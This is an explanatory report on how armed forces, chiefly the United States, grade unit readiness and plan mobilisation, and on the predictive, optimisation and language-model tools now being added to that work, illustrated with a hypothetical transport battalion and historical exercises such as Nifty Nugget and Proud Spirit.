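# Relying on artificial intelligence in military readiness and mobilisation planning

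## What is military readiness, and how does it feed a mobilisation?

Military readiness is the ability of a unit or a whole force to carry out the missions it exists for or has been assigned. Armed forces track it in peacetime by counting people, equipment and completed training, and by asking commanders what their units could do if ordered. Mobilisation is the move to a war footing, in which the state calls up reservists or conscripts, fills out its units and sends them where it needs them. A staff that has to find dozens of units in a few weeks will start from whatever its peacetime readiness records show.

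Armed forces are now adding predictive models and language models to the systems that hold those records. Estimates from these models could come to influence which units go first, whom the state calls up and how soon. Direct evidence of AI use in a real mobilisation is scarce. The grading system underneath these tools is much older and uses only arithmetic and some human judgement.

The United States is the best worked example because its grading rules are public, although the grades are secret. Hull (2026), who has worked as a readiness official in the Marine Corps and the Pentagon, reports in *Ready or Not* that the other countries he has dealt with all rate their battalions and brigades by resources but lack a system that joins the services together. The American system is the Defense Readiness Reporting System (DRRS), a classified database into which thousands of units report. *Title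 10* of the U.S. Code requires it to hold information on resources, force posture, mission assessments and predicted changes in all of these. The law leaves the choice of metrics to the Pentagon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Congressional Research Service adds that readiness, in its usual narrow sense, takes the size of the force and the type of its equipment as given, so a small army with old tanks can be fully ready.

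### How a unit gets its grade

A unit's readiness rating is a grade based on its people, equipment and training. The American version, the C-level, runs from C-1 (able to undertake its full wartime mission) to C-4 (needs more resources or training first). C-5 is for units that are unavailable, for instance because they are converting to new equipment. The C-level is based on four measured areas, each with its own letter. The staff divide what the unit has by what it should have, round to a whole percentage and look up the grade. The thresholds below, for units without aircraft, come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Force Readiness Reporting* (2011), which Hull still uses in 2026.

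| Measured area | Calculation | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel (P), total | people available ÷ wartime strength | 90% or more | 80–89% | 70–79% | under 70% |
| Personnel (P), critical specialties | qualified people ÷ critical posts | 85% or more | 75–84% | 65–74% | under 65% |
| Equipment on hand (S) | items held ÷ wartime requirement | 90% or more | 80–89% | 65–79% | under 65% |
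| Equipment condition (R) | working items ÷ items on hand | 90% or more | 70–89% | 60–69% | under 60% |
| Training (T) | ready crews ÷ crews assigned, or tasks trained ÷ tasks required | 85% or more | 70–84% | 55–69% | under 55% |

A hypothetical reserve transport battalion has a wartime strength of 500. On reporting day, 465 people are available (93 per cent, P-1), but only 43 of its 60 critical posts, mostly for mechanics, have qualified people (72 per cent, P-3). The staff must report the worse of the two figures, so the battalion's personnel grade is P-3. It has 110 of the 120 trucks it needs (92 per cent, S-1). Of those 110 trucks, 88 work (80 per cent, R-2), and 41 of its 50 crews are ready (82 per cent, T-2). Its support equipment, which the staff score separately, does no worse.

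The overall grade equals the worst of the four areas, so the battalion reports C-3. The Joint Chiefs define this as being able to undertake many, but not all, portions of its wartime missions and needing significant compensation for its deficiencies. Thirty extra clerks would not change the grade, but two extra qualified mechanics would bring the critical posts to 75 per cent filled, which would raise the personnel grade to P-2 and the whole battalion to C-2. A very small error in the records can therefore change a large unit's overall grade, which matters to planners.

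A unit's C-level does not show how soon the unit could be fully ready. When the Army introduced C-levels in 1963, Hull recounts, C-2 meant that a unit could reach C-1 within five days, C-3 within 20 and C-4 within 60. The services later dropped these fixed times because how fast a unit recovers depends heavily on things its own staff can neither see nor control. The loss matters for mobilisation, because planners often most want to know how soon a unit will be ready. The Joint Chiefs also caution that C-levels alone do not predict how a unit will perform in combat.

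Most of the raw numbers come from other databases. In a Marine unit, according to Semper Admin's *Deployments Exercises Operations*, the personnel chief, the operations officer and the logistics officer each pull their own share of the data, and the commander signs the result. Under the 2011 rules, a commander who thought the calculated overall C-level was misleading could raise or lower it, giving the reason in the remarks, but could not change the four grades beneath it. The current policy, the Department of Defense's *Readiness Reporting Guidance for the Defense Readiness Reporting System* (2024), bars unit commanders from changing the C-level on subjective grounds unless a general or admiral in the chain of command waives the ban. The commander must then record who granted the waiver and why the grade changed. In the U.S. Space Force, requests for an upgrade go to the field command's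 operations staff, with a 24-hour target for coordination.

When a commander upgrades or downgrades a readiness rating, the change is an override, meaning a recorded decision by a responsible person to depart from a system's output. Commanders were doing this long before anyone proposed using AI in the process. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to report the number of upgrades and downgrades in each armed force to Congress, which gives legislators one way to look for inflated reporting. Until December 2024, the law also required the commander's rationale for each change, but it now requires only the totals.

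Commanders have more room for judgement in a separate assessment of whether the unit can perform its mission. Planners break each mission into essential tasks, each with the conditions under which the unit must perform it and a standard for success. Commanders answer "yes", "qualified yes" or "no", and the Department of Defense tells them to weigh experience, judgement, the threat and demonstrated performance as well as resources. The one link between the two assessments is that a unit at C-3 or C-4 cannot report being fully capable of its core mission, the one it was designed for. It may still be fully capable of a less demanding mission. The transport battalion has too few mechanics for a war, but its commander might still answer "yes" for hauling flood-relief supplies at home. The U.S. Army's *Army Unit Status Reporting* (2010) gave assigned missions of this kind their own grade, the A-level.

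### What happens in a mobilisation

Mobilisation usually starts with political authorisation, followed by choosing units and then notifying, screening, training and moving people. Countries differ in how they mobilise, and the stages overlap in practice. Each stage uses a different layer of the readiness data.

Mobilisation starts with political authorisation, when ministers or a president decide how large a call-up to order and under which legal power. They use summaries of how many units of each type are ready and whether the force as a whole could carry out its war plans, rather than details about individual battalions. In the United States, the U.S. Code requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs to send Congress a written judgement twice a year on whether the force could carry out those plans.

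Staffs then choose the units, and this is the step that C-levels and mission assessments affect most directly. The Department of Defense says one purpose of DRRS is to support "global force management", the process of matching forces to commands and missions. A planner who needs three transport battalions can filter for those at C-1 or C-2, which excludes our battalion because it lacks two mechanics. The planner can also fill a unit's gaps in the plan. Hull describes the grades as blocks that staffs can move about, taking people or equipment from one unready unit to complete another. A neighbouring battalion at C-4 might supply the mechanics, but it would then be even less ready.

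To notify people, staff must turn a list of units into a list of names, and the C-level does not help with this. They need each person's current address, rank, specialty and remaining obligation to serve. For organised reserve units, this information is in the personnel records, which are also the source of the P-level. States with conscription rely on a call-up register, a database of people liable for military service, which officials use to select and summon them.

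When people report for duty, doctors and clerks check who is deployable, meaning medically, legally and administratively able to go on operations. They use individual medical and personnel records, and their checks show whether the unit's peacetime grade still holds for the people who turn up. If five of the battalion's 43 qualified specialists fail the medical, it fills only 38 of its 60 critical posts, or 63 per cent. That is P-4, so the battalion that planners chose at C-3 is now at C-4. The processing centres can also be a bottleneck, and the Department of Defense requires them to report their own readiness in DRRS.

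Training comes next. Planners need the records behind the T-level more than the rating itself, because they have to know which crews must train on which tasks, and for how many days on which range. The training days count against the legal limit on the call-up. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Hull writes, the authority the Army used allowed 12 months in total, including preparation and demobilisation. Reserve units therefore could not serve the Army's standard 12 months overseas, and some regular units stayed for 15 months or longer.

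Transport comes last, and movement planners need to know what equipment the unit holds and whether it works. The S- and R-levels and the inventories behind them provide this information. Planners also need to know the state of airfields, ports and railways, which military installations report through DRRS. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, readiness data feed the computer systems used to plan joint operations and track transport. An outdated entry about a truck can therefore lead to a wrong figure in a loading plan.

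### Four kinds of software

Much of this work is already computerised, and "AI for readiness" can mean several things. The general term is decision support system, meaning software that analyses data and offers estimates or recommendations that a person may accept or reject. In *Risk Management of Strategic Readiness*, a study for the Pentagon by the research organisation RAND, Phillips, Pollmann and colleagues (2025) found that the Pentagon has abundant readiness data but struggles to turn them into timely assessments, because it lacks analytic tools and is unsure of the data's quality. They recommended more dashboards, modelling and simulation, and AI "co-pilots". Their recommendation leaves open how well such tools would work in a crisis.

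A dashboard displays what the records contain. It might show the transport battalion as an amber square on a map, which a user can click to see the shortage of mechanics. It typically goes wrong by showing an outdated or incorrect entry as current fact.

Predictive models estimate something that nobody yet knows, such as the chance that a particular mechanic will pass the medical or the grade that the battalion will hold in 60 days. The old rules set a modest precedent by letting staffs count people and equipment that they expected to be ready within a response time of up to 72 hours. A model's probabilities need to be calibrated, so that about 80 per cent of the soldiers given an 80 per cent chance of being deployable turn out to be deployable. Hull, who worked on the Pentagon's own forecasting effort, the Readiness Decision Impact Model, considers day-to-day forecasts far more reliable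 now that years of data exist. He regards forecasting for a major conflict as harder, because staff rotations, retention and repair money would then follow different rules. Statisticians use the term "distribution shift" for such a gap between the conditions in which a model learned and those in which people use it.

An optimiser searches for the best choice under stated limits. Given 12 transport battalions, it could find the three that would reach the port soonest, with none rated below C-2. Many optimisers use no machine learning, and they do not check whether the ratings they receive are accurate. They also optimise only for the goal they are given. If that goal is speed to the port, the software may select a region's only battalion able to help in a flood, unless a planner has ruled this out.

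Language models, the technology behind chatbots, produce text. They could condense the written comments of several hundred commanders into a page, or answer a question about why the transport battalion is at C-3. They could also give a plausible reason that appears in none of the reports. Developers can combine all four kinds in one product, so that an officer who types a question in plain English receives a fluent paragraph based on an optimiser's ranking, which is itself based on a model's forecast. The paragraph may not show which parts are records and which are guesses.

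### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing problems the system did not flag. Suppose the software forecasts that the transport battalion will be at C-2 by the end of the month and raises no warning about its mechanics. A planner orders the battalion to the port without reading the commander's comments, which she could have opened in a few seconds. They report that four of the mechanics hold lapsed certificates.

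Algorithm aversion is the rejection of automated advice that is correct, or more reliable than one's own judgement. For example, a model that has predicted more accurately than commanders in past exercises forecasts that eight of the battalion's specialists will fail their medicals. The commander knows all eight and thinks they are fit, so he or she does not ask for replacements.

A single outcome rarely shows which of these errors, if either, an officer has made. The eight specialists might all pass even though ignoring the model was unwise. Distinguishing these errors from sensible trust or doubt requires knowing how often the software and the officer have each been right in similar past cases.

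## Which AI tools do armed forces use to assess readiness?

On 20 May 2026 Maurice Todd, the Pentagon's Assistant Secretary for Readiness, told a Senate subcommittee that AI and related analytics allow a shift "from reactive reporting to predictive force generation". Commanders would learn of a shortage before it arose, rather than from the next report. Todd's written testimony, *Statement by Dr. Maurice L. Todd* (2026), says his office had already delivered automated dashboards that forecast the impact of decisions, and was working with industry partners to integrate such tools into its readiness systems. A tool for predicting medical readiness was still in development.

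His testimony is good evidence that the dashboards exist, but he did not name them or identify the commanders who use them. He described their forecasts as "high-fidelity" but gave no figures on how often they had come true.

Most of the public detail concerns American tools. Some of those below assess readiness directly, while others predict something that feeds into it.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | Main users | Public status |
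|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERIT | Army medical and personnel records | Chance that a soldier will enter the disability system | Doctors, commanders | Developer calls it available, but was still testing it in Army units |
| Medical Readiness Predictive Analytic tool | Not public | Injured people sorted by whether they can recover | Military health staff | In development, May 2026 |
| Readiness Decision Impact Model | Records from many Pentagon databases | Later effect of a deployment on a unit | Senior leaders | In development in 2022; present status unclear |
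| CASTLE | Air Force promotion, retention and recruitment records | Projected size and make-up of the workforce | Manpower planners, senior leaders | In testing, January 2026 |
| Equipment-failure predictors | Sensor readings and maintenance data | Parts likely to fail soon | Maintenance crews | In partial use by 2022 |
| Monument | Data on weapon systems and their parts | Parts whose purchase would most improve readiness | Logistics and budget officials | In use, May 2026, according to the Pentagon |
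| COA-GPT | A planner's instructions and map drawings | Draft plans to compare | Planning staffs | Experiment, July 2026 |

### The case for forecasting

The information a commander needs is often in the Pentagon's records, but finding it is slow. Military Times reported in *New data model predicts how deployments affect future readiness* (2022) that working out how one deployment would affect later readiness could take weeks, because staff had to gather information from hundreds of databases. Advana, the Pentagon's central data platform, alone draws on 437 source systems, according to the Pentagon Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026). The Army's Deputy Under Secretary, David Fitzgerald, told Federal News Network in *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) that many of the Army's business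 systems remain isolated, outdated and dependent on manual entry.

Readiness ratings also mostly describe the present. RAND's *Rethinking Readiness* criticises existing assessments for concentrating on short-term preparedness without weighing today's demands against those of later years. The transport battalion from the previous section might report C-2 today even though four of its mechanics are due to leave in the spring. A forecast in the autumn would give the battalion months to train replacements before the gap appeared in an April report.

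This is a good argument for trying the tools, but part of the benefit would come simply from joining the databases. Fitzgerald said the Army spent a lot of time cleaning its data before it could start using AI for budgeting, and that it was retiring 33 old systems and merging another 12.

Advana, the underlying data platform, has also been unstable. Current and former officials said that staff cuts were crippling progress on it, Defense One reported in *Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform* (2025). The Pentagon's financial report for fiscal 2025 then left out Advana's performance for the first time since the platform began, according to DefenseScoop's *Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report*. In January 2026 the Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, reorganised the platform through a memo, *Transforming Advana to Accelerate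 Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability*, which makes quality checks on incoming readiness data a priority. Any forecasting tool that relies on Advana will have to cope with these changes.

### Who will become non-deployable?

MERIT, the Medical Evaluation Readiness Information Toolset, is the best documented of the personnel tools. It estimates whether a doctor will refer a soldier to the Disability Evaluation System, which determines whether an ill or injured person can stay in the forces. Its developers used 19 years of records on over three million Army personnel to build a separate model for each of the 24 conditions that have accounted for more than 90 per cent of referrals since 2000.

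The developers describe the method in *Medical Evaluation Readiness Information Toolset (MERIT)* (2023). For each condition, the software condenses a soldier's medical visits into a "Disease Severity Index", which gives recent visits more weight than old ones. A statistical model then combines the index with other information from the soldier's records to estimate the chance of referral. MITRE, the non-profit organisation that developed the software, states in *MERIT Delivers on Its Name with AI to Improve Military Medical Readiness* that the estimate covers the next six months.

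The dashboard shows doctors how the probability has changed over time, and commanders and senior leaders have their own views of the data. In *The Right Information in the Right Hands at the Right Time*, by JAIC, the Pentagon's former AI centre, Michelle Padgett of the project team gave a hypothetical example in which the dashboard could tell a commander that a unit was 85 per cent ready and would fall to 75 per cent in six months.

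The developers report an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.919 for every condition. The AUC is the chance that a model will give a higher score to a randomly chosen soldier whom a doctor referred than to one whom no doctor referred. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The result is strong, but it comes from the developers and from historical records. The AUC also does not measure how many of the soldiers the software flags would go on to be referred.

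The larger difficulty in using MERIT for a mobilisation is that it predicts whether soldiers will enter the disability system, rather than whether they can deploy. A soldier with a broken ankle may be unable to deploy next month without ever entering that system. Another may be awaiting a decision on a long-term condition that the call-up doctors already know about. A low MERIT score is therefore a poor substitute for a medical examination at the processing centre.

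It is hard to tell how far MERIT got. JAIC described a prototype that medical staff were about to try. MITRE later called the tool "now available" to doctors and unit commanders, but said in the same account that it was still testing the interface in Army units. MITRE expected MERIT to shorten the period before referral by 180 days and potentially save billions of dollars, but did not present these figures as measured savings.

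By May 2026, Todd was citing MERIT as "previous experience" for the new medical tool. The Pentagon wants to identify injured people who have not recovered, separate those who can recover from those who cannot, start treatment, and decide whether each person returns to duty or goes before a medical board. Todd did not explain which of these steps the software would perform and which doctors would still perform, but Padgett had said explicitly that MERIT made no clinical decisions.

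One experiment comes much closer to what matters in a call-up by predicting whether service members are medically fit to deploy. American service members must complete a health assessment that determines this within 120 days before deploying. *Pre-Deployment Health Assessments*, by Chao, Boltz and colleagues at the Naval Health Research Center, used machine learning to predict the outcome for 27,451 active-duty personnel assessed between 2012 and 2022, of whom 8 per cent were not deployable.

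The study's best model achieved an AUC of 0.845 when tested on 5,491 people, of whom 440 were not deployable. It identified about 245 of those 440 (56 per cent) and missed about 195. It also wrongly flagged about 480 deployable people, so only 34 per cent of the people it flagged were truly not deployable. Its overall accuracy was 87.7 per cent, lower than the 92 per cent that would result from classifying everybody as deployable.

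That comparison somewhat understates the model's usefulness, since declaring everybody fit would catch none of the 440. But the false alarms would create a lot of work for doctors, and a planner who relied on the model alone would send many people who could not deploy. The most influential input was an answer on the assessment form about whether the person was already on restricted duty or before a medical board, which a clerk could read without machine learning. Chao and colleagues concluded that future models needed more balanced performance. They studied only active-duty personnel, so their results do not show how well such a model would work for reservists, whose military medical records may be much thinner.

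Older, less ambitious tools include the U.S. Army's *Medical Readiness Assessment Tool (MRAT)*, which gave leaders monthly health reports on their units from data that the Army already held. Many studies have tried to predict injuries, but few of the resulting models are ready to guide treatment, according to *A machine learning framework to classify musculoskeletal injury risk groups*. In September 2026 the Army was introducing a fitness management system to give soldiers and leaders "data-driven insights", but its leaders worried about "data fatigue" (Seck, 2026, *Army leaders wary of 'data fatigue' as fitness management system rolls out*).

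### What will a deployment cost later?

The Readiness Decision Impact Model was the Pentagon's attempt to estimate the effects of sending units abroad, which uses up equipment, training time and people's willingness to serve. These effects may take years to appear. The model began in the Marine Corps, and by December 2022 the Pentagon's readiness office was developing it for the whole department.

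A senior leader might ask how extending a squadron's deployment now would affect its maintenance in two years. The software would draw the relevant records from several databases and return an estimate within minutes. Kimberly Jackson, then the deputy assistant secretary for force readiness, told Military Times that the estimate might not change a decision but would help leaders better understand the trade-offs and how to limit the damage. If the squadron had to stay deployed, leaders could set aside money and workshop time for its return.

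Jackson planned to have an aviation maintenance model ready by spring 2023. She hoped to add training later, although it was perhaps the hardest part to quantify because its quality varies so much. She wanted the Pentagon eventually to use the model's estimates routinely in all its decisions.

It is unclear whether that happened. Todd's dashboards, which include "impact forecasting", sound similar, but he did not name the model. Hull's confidence in day-to-day forecasts is useful testimony, but Hull worked on the project, so it is not an independent test. Such a test could compare a spring 2023 estimate of a squadron's maintenance two years later with the squadron's actual condition in 2025, but no such comparison appears to be public.

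Even accurate forecasts would have the same limits as the ratings. Jackson acknowledged that a unit with a low rating might be very capable. Nora Bensahel, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, told Military Times that readiness indicators "can't tell you anything about adaptability" (*The US military measures readiness. What about adaptability?*, 2026).

The Air Force is testing CASTLE, a tool that uses decades of data on promotion, retention and recruitment to project its workforce much further ahead. Planners can change a policy, such as the promotion rate, and see the projected effect. An Air Force analyst said in DVIDS's *AFMAA uses AI to predict Air Force's future* (2026) that a manpower decision takes 30 years to have its full effect, and that predictions become less certain after the first year or two. The Air Force expects CASTLE to be more accurate than traditional methods but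 has not published a comparison.

CASTLE could influence how many people the Air Force promotes or retrains. Software that recommends a particular captain for promotion or picks a particular reservist for a posting is very different, and evidence about one kind of tool should not be used to support the other. The Army is building similar "what if" tools for its budget. Fitzgerald gave the example of how a change in the size of the force would affect what the Army could spend on munitions, which staff currently take weeks to work out by hand.

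### Which equipment will fail?

Forecasting when a truck will need repair is easier to justify than forecasting a person's career. Sensors and maintenance records can show that a part is wearing out, so the crew can replace it before it breaks. This could keep more of the transport battalion's trucks working and so protect the battalion's R-level.

The armed forces have used such tools for some time. The Cipher Brief's *Is AI the right fit for predictive military maintenance?* describes two audits from 2022, one by the Pentagon's Inspector General and one by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Army had equipped Black Hawk helicopters with software that detects when a part's performance is declining, and the Navy had a similar tool for its F/A-18 jets. An Army truck maintenance unit in Hawaii used predictive methods to reschedule tasks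 such as oil changes, saving 6,100 hours of labour in 2018.

In the Navy's first trial aboard a ship, the crew did not act on the software's prompts, partly because some of its algorithms were wrong. For a second trial on the same ship, the Navy corrected the algorithms and coached the crew, who then acted on more of the prompts. Because the Navy made both changes at once, it is impossible to tell from the trial how much each one helped. The crew had good reason to doubt the advice in the first trial, so their refusal to follow it was not clearly a case of algorithm aversion.

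The GAO concluded that the services had not consistently adopted predictive maintenance or tracked their progress. The hours saved in one unit and the prompts followed on one ship do not measure how often the software correctly predicted a failure. Both audits are four years old, and the services may have fielded more since then.

Monument, a newer Pentagon tool, helps with budget decisions. It calculates which shortages do the most harm to a type of weapon, so that officials can estimate how much a given purchase of parts would improve readiness. *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges* (Luckenbaugh, 2026) reports that Patrick Kelleher, the deputy assistant secretary for materiel readiness, said the tool already helps officials agree on what to fund. He gave no figures on whether the purchases had the predicted effect. He also warned that the Pentagon lacks the people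 to fit the parts, and that there is "no short-term fix".

*This AI tool could transform Army maintenance* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that an Army official was promoting another maintenance tool in October 2026 as a way to relieve soldiers of administrative work. This goal is more modest than predicting failures and easier to check, because the Army can measure how long the paperwork takes with and without the tool.

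### Can a commander simply ask?

*Ready for Strategic Readiness?* (Phillips, Pollmann and colleagues, 2025), the brief that accompanies their RAND study, argues for language models mainly on the grounds that much of the valuable information about readiness is in reports, assessments and memos. Dashboards cannot use these documents because they need data in tables. A dashboard can count a battalion's missing mechanics, for example, but the reason they are missing may appear only in the commander's written remarks.

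The study concerned "strategic readiness", a concept the Pentagon formally adopted in 2023 to cover longer-term preparedness as well as units' current condition. Mobilisation is one of its dimensions. The researchers reviewed policies and earlier literature, interviewed Pentagon officials and questioned a panel of experts. They also examined the Pentagon's data models and experimented with using AI to support their own analysis.

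Phillips and colleagues view AI tools favourably, writing that they already let analysts search many sources, summarise text and identify trends across databases in ways that were not possible before. However, neither the brief nor the study's published summary reports an error rate for the experiment or a comparison with analysts working without AI. Their recommendation is informed expert opinion about what the tools could do and should carry less weight than a measured result.

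The study also found that the Pentagon's definition of strategic readiness does not explain how to measure its dimensions or how they affect one another, a gap that better software cannot fix. Two officers could therefore ask a language model whether the force is ready to mobilise, get different answers and have no agreed way to tell which is right. Staff can check the answer to a narrower question, such as how many transport battalions lack mechanics.

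For a question like that, developers commonly use "retrieval-augmented generation". The software searches the unit reports for relevant passages and gives them to the language model, which writes an answer based on them. An officer can check the answer if the software also shows the passages. But the search may miss a report, and the model may still misstate what it receives. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models*, a research question from Air Force intelligence staff, lists invented facts and sources among the problems they want researchers to address.

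The Army's COA-GPT uses a language model to draft and compare courses of action for planning staffs, who can direct it by drawing on a shared map. The Army tested it in a large exercise in California in July 2026 and says it could cut planning from hours or days to seconds, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Drafting a battle plan is a different task from reporting a battalion's readiness, however, and a plan drafted quickly may still rest on outdated readiness records.

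### Outside the United States

There is much less public evidence from other countries. NATO has adopted the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The system combines military data from many sources and lets users add AI applications. All 32 member states have access to it, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. The NATO colonel responsible for introducing the system said that senior commanders supported it, but many officers of his own rank preferred to keep using PowerPoint.

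NATO presents Maven as essential to "warfighting readiness", using the word more broadly than a readiness rating does. Maven helps allied staffs share information and run operations. Its adoption does not show that Britain, Poland or any other member uses AI to predict which of its soldiers will be deployable. Hull observes that other countries lack a readiness system that joins their services together. This may help to explain the difference, because a forecasting model needs consistent past records to learn from. Several countries have large computerised call-up registers, but a register can select people by fixed rules without forecasting anything about them.

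## How could an automated readiness estimate change a command decision?

No public record shows an AI estimate changing a decision to mobilise. Readers can still trace how one would, because the new software fits between records, grades and staff work that already exist. The example is again the transport battalion, with invented numbers. The historical evidence comes from exercises and computers of the 1970s and 1980s, none of which used modern AI.

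### From the unit record to the decision

The battalion has recruited since its last report, and its records now list 47 qualified people for its 60 critical posts. Four of those people are mechanics whose certificates have lapsed, but no clerk has entered this yet, so the true figure is 43.

A predictive model uses the records of all 47 to estimate that 46 will be deployable in 30 days. It gives an 85 per cent chance that at least 45 will be, which is the number the battalion needs for C-2. The remaining 15 per cent allows for people who might fall ill or leave. Unless the developers have measured how often such records are wrong, that 15 per cent does not allow for the lapsed certificates, so the 85 per cent is too high.

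A map then shows the estimate as a colour. Its designers chose to colour a unit green if it has less than a 20 per cent chance of missing its grade, so the battalion is green. A battalion with a 1 per cent chance is also green, and a planner cannot tell the two apart without checking the figures. The colours are useful because nobody can weigh several hundred probabilities at once. But whoever set the boundary at 20 per cent decided how much risk was acceptable, probably long before the crisis and without knowing what the units would have to do.

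The planner needs three transport battalions at the port by day 30. She finds three green ones, each with an 85 per cent chance of being at C-2, and writes in her recommendation that three battalions will be available. If their risks are independent, the chance that all three will be at C-2 is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61 per cent. If the risks have a common cause, such as a personnel office that records lapsed certificates late for every unit, the chance that all three will be at C-2 is higher, but so is the chance that none will be.

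The commander has an hour to approve one line in a briefing. The line doesn't include a probability, the date of the underlying records or any mention of certificates. A good staff officer would volunteer this information, and a careful commander would ask for it. Experiments on automation bias test how often people take such steps.

A fluent explanation from a language model could make the problem worse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such models can make users more likely to accept a bad recommendation. The warning is based on expert analysis of decision support for military operations in general, not on a test of readiness tools. CSET also says some uncertainty will remain however good the software is. The staff can count the mechanics in 30 days' time, but whether three battalions are enough depends partly on the enemy.

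### When a small error reverses the decision

Whether any of this matters depends on how close the decision was. Take a force abroad that may run short of supplies if it has to rely on the regular army's trucks. Let p be the chance of a shortfall without the reserve battalion, L the loss if the shortfall happens, and C the cost of activating the battalion, in the same units as L. A commander who wants the lowest expected loss should activate the battalion if

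p × L > C,

which is the same as activating it if p is greater than C ÷ L.

With L = 10 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.10. The software estimates p at 0.05, so the expected loss from leaving the battalion at home is 0.5. This is less than the cost of activating it, so the battalion stays at home. If the true chance is 0.15, the expected loss is 1.5 and the commander should have activated the battalion. The mistake makes the average outcome worse by 0.5. It would also be hard to notice, because there would be no shortfall in 17 cases out of 20, and everybody would think the estimate had been fine.

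A display that is green below 0.20 looks the same at 0.05 and 0.15, so even a perfect model that returned 0.15 would not help a commander who saw only the colour. A boundary of 0.20 is right when the loss is five times the cost, but here it is ten times, which puts the threshold at 0.10. The ratio can also change quickly in a crisis. If the force abroad comes under attack and L rises to 50, the threshold falls to 0.02. The commander should then activate the battalion whether p is 0.05 or 0.15, so the model's error, though unchanged, no longer affects the decision.

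Readiness estimates affect this calculation in two places. If the software overstates the readiness of the regular transport units, p will be too low and the commander may not activate the reserves. The formula also assumes that the reserve battalion would prevent the shortfall if activated. If the battalion has only a probability r of being ready, the test becomes p × r × L > C. With p at 0.15 and r at 0.6, the left side is 0.9, so activation is no longer worth its cost. The commander should then look for another battalion, or for mechanics who could improve this one's readiness.

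Overstated readiness sends unprepared units to the port, where other units are counting on their trucks. Understated readiness leads to unnecessary call-ups. If the true chance of a shortfall is 0.05 and the software returns 0.15, the state acts at a cost of 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.5, and several hundred people leave their jobs unnecessarily. When the estimate covers a whole country's forces, understating readiness can also make a government feel dangerously weak and tempt it to act before things get worse. A developer therefore cannot make the software safe by lowering every estimate, because that would protect against sending unready units but make early call-ups more likely.

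The lost caveats matter here too. Suppose the software's best estimate is 0.08, but anything from 0.02 to 0.25 is plausible. On the best estimate alone, the battalion stays at home. But the range extends well above the 0.10 threshold, so an hour spent telephoning the regular units could change the decision. If the whole range were below 0.10, the calls would be a waste of time. A commander who receives only the 0.08, or only a green square, cannot tell whether the calls are worth making.

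The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers to the US president, argued for much the same approach to intelligence in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The Board had reviewed how American analysts judged Soviet fears of war in the early 1980s. It criticised them for arriving at a single strong conclusion, and their caveats had been lost even though no computer was involved. The Board wanted analysts to weigh each serious interpretation by both its probability and the harm that would result if the government wrongly rejected it. An unlikely interpretation could then still justify precautions.

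### Nifty Nugget and Proud Spirit

In October 1978 the United States simulated a mobilisation for a conventional war in Europe. The exercise, Nifty Nugget, lasted 21 days and involved 24 military commands and 30 civilian agencies. Staffs worked on paper and with computers, and no units mobilised. The Logistics Management Institute's *Evaluation Plan* (1978) lists the weaknesses the evaluators expected to find. They suspected that the Pentagon lacked adequate information on the readiness of munitions, weapons and supplies, and had no responsive way to decide how to allocate a call-up of 50,000 reservists.

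Air Force Magazine's *Up From Nifty Nugget* (1983) describes a simulated war in which about 400,000 reinforcements and 350,000 tons of ammunition had to reach Europe. Much of this never arrived, and the American side lost. A Pentagon report in June 1980 found that when staffs had to carry out the plans for several regions at once, the plans together "called for many more aircraft than could be made available". Air Force officials acknowledged that flying all the outsize equipment to Europe might have taken ten times the 77 C-5A transport aircraft they had.

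Competent planners can get into this position by checking each plan separately. If a country has 100 transport aircraft and its three regional plans need 60, 50 and 40, each plan is feasible by itself, and each staff can truthfully report that the aircraft exist. But the three plans together need 150. A tool that scored each plan separately would repeat the mistake and rate all three as feasible.

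Nifty Nugget partly supports the case for better software, because an optimiser with all three plans and one list of aircraft would find the clash at once. The Pentagon responded by creating a Joint Deployment Agency, which merged the schedules of the separate air, sea and land transport organisations into one system. Officials later credited that system with fixing much of the confusion. But software can only count the demands that somebody has thought of. In the exercise, the shortage of medical care in Europe meant flying many casualties home, and for every three evacuation flights the Air Force needed another aircraft to carry the medical kits back. The planners had not allowed for those extra flights.

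During Proud Spirit, a 13-day exercise in November 1980, American commanders relied on the Worldwide Military Command and Control System, a network of computers that held information on the state of their forces. So many of them asked about the readiness and location of units that one computer diverted the questions into a storage buffer until the rush was over. Technicians needed twelve hours to retrieve the information, and by then it was out of date, according to Air Force Magazine.

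During a mobilisation, a few failed medicals could move the transport battalion from C-3 to C-4 within twelve hours. A grade that was right when the computer produced it would then be wrong when the commander read it. The grade itself would not show that it was out of date, so the commander would also need to see the time of the underlying record.

The delay was part of a longer record of trouble. In the 1960s the network had consisted of 158 separate computer systems at 81 locations, and GAO's *Problems Associated With the Worldwide Military Command and Control System* (1979) reported little if any improvement since. Two years later, GAO's *The World Wide Military Command And Control Information System* (1981) described the network as having a "very limited capability" to give commanders timely, accurate and complete information, especially in a crisis. The Pentagon generally disagreed with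 GAO's conclusions. But Maiello (1986), in *Keeping WWMCCS Up*, a staff college paper by an Army major who had worked on the system, still complained that jams were leaving planners with outdated figures on the status of forces. He put the network's reliability at more than 97 per cent, but that figure does not rule out delays during the few hours when everybody needs the system.

Modern computers are much faster, so the same failure is less likely. But the rush of questions would be just as large, and a forecast would still have to wait for clerks to enter new records. A staff that had practised working without the system could at least use the telephone. Both exercises show that readiness information can be incomplete or late when commanders most need it, though neither shows a commander making a wrong decision because of a computer.

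### The Soviet model and RYAN

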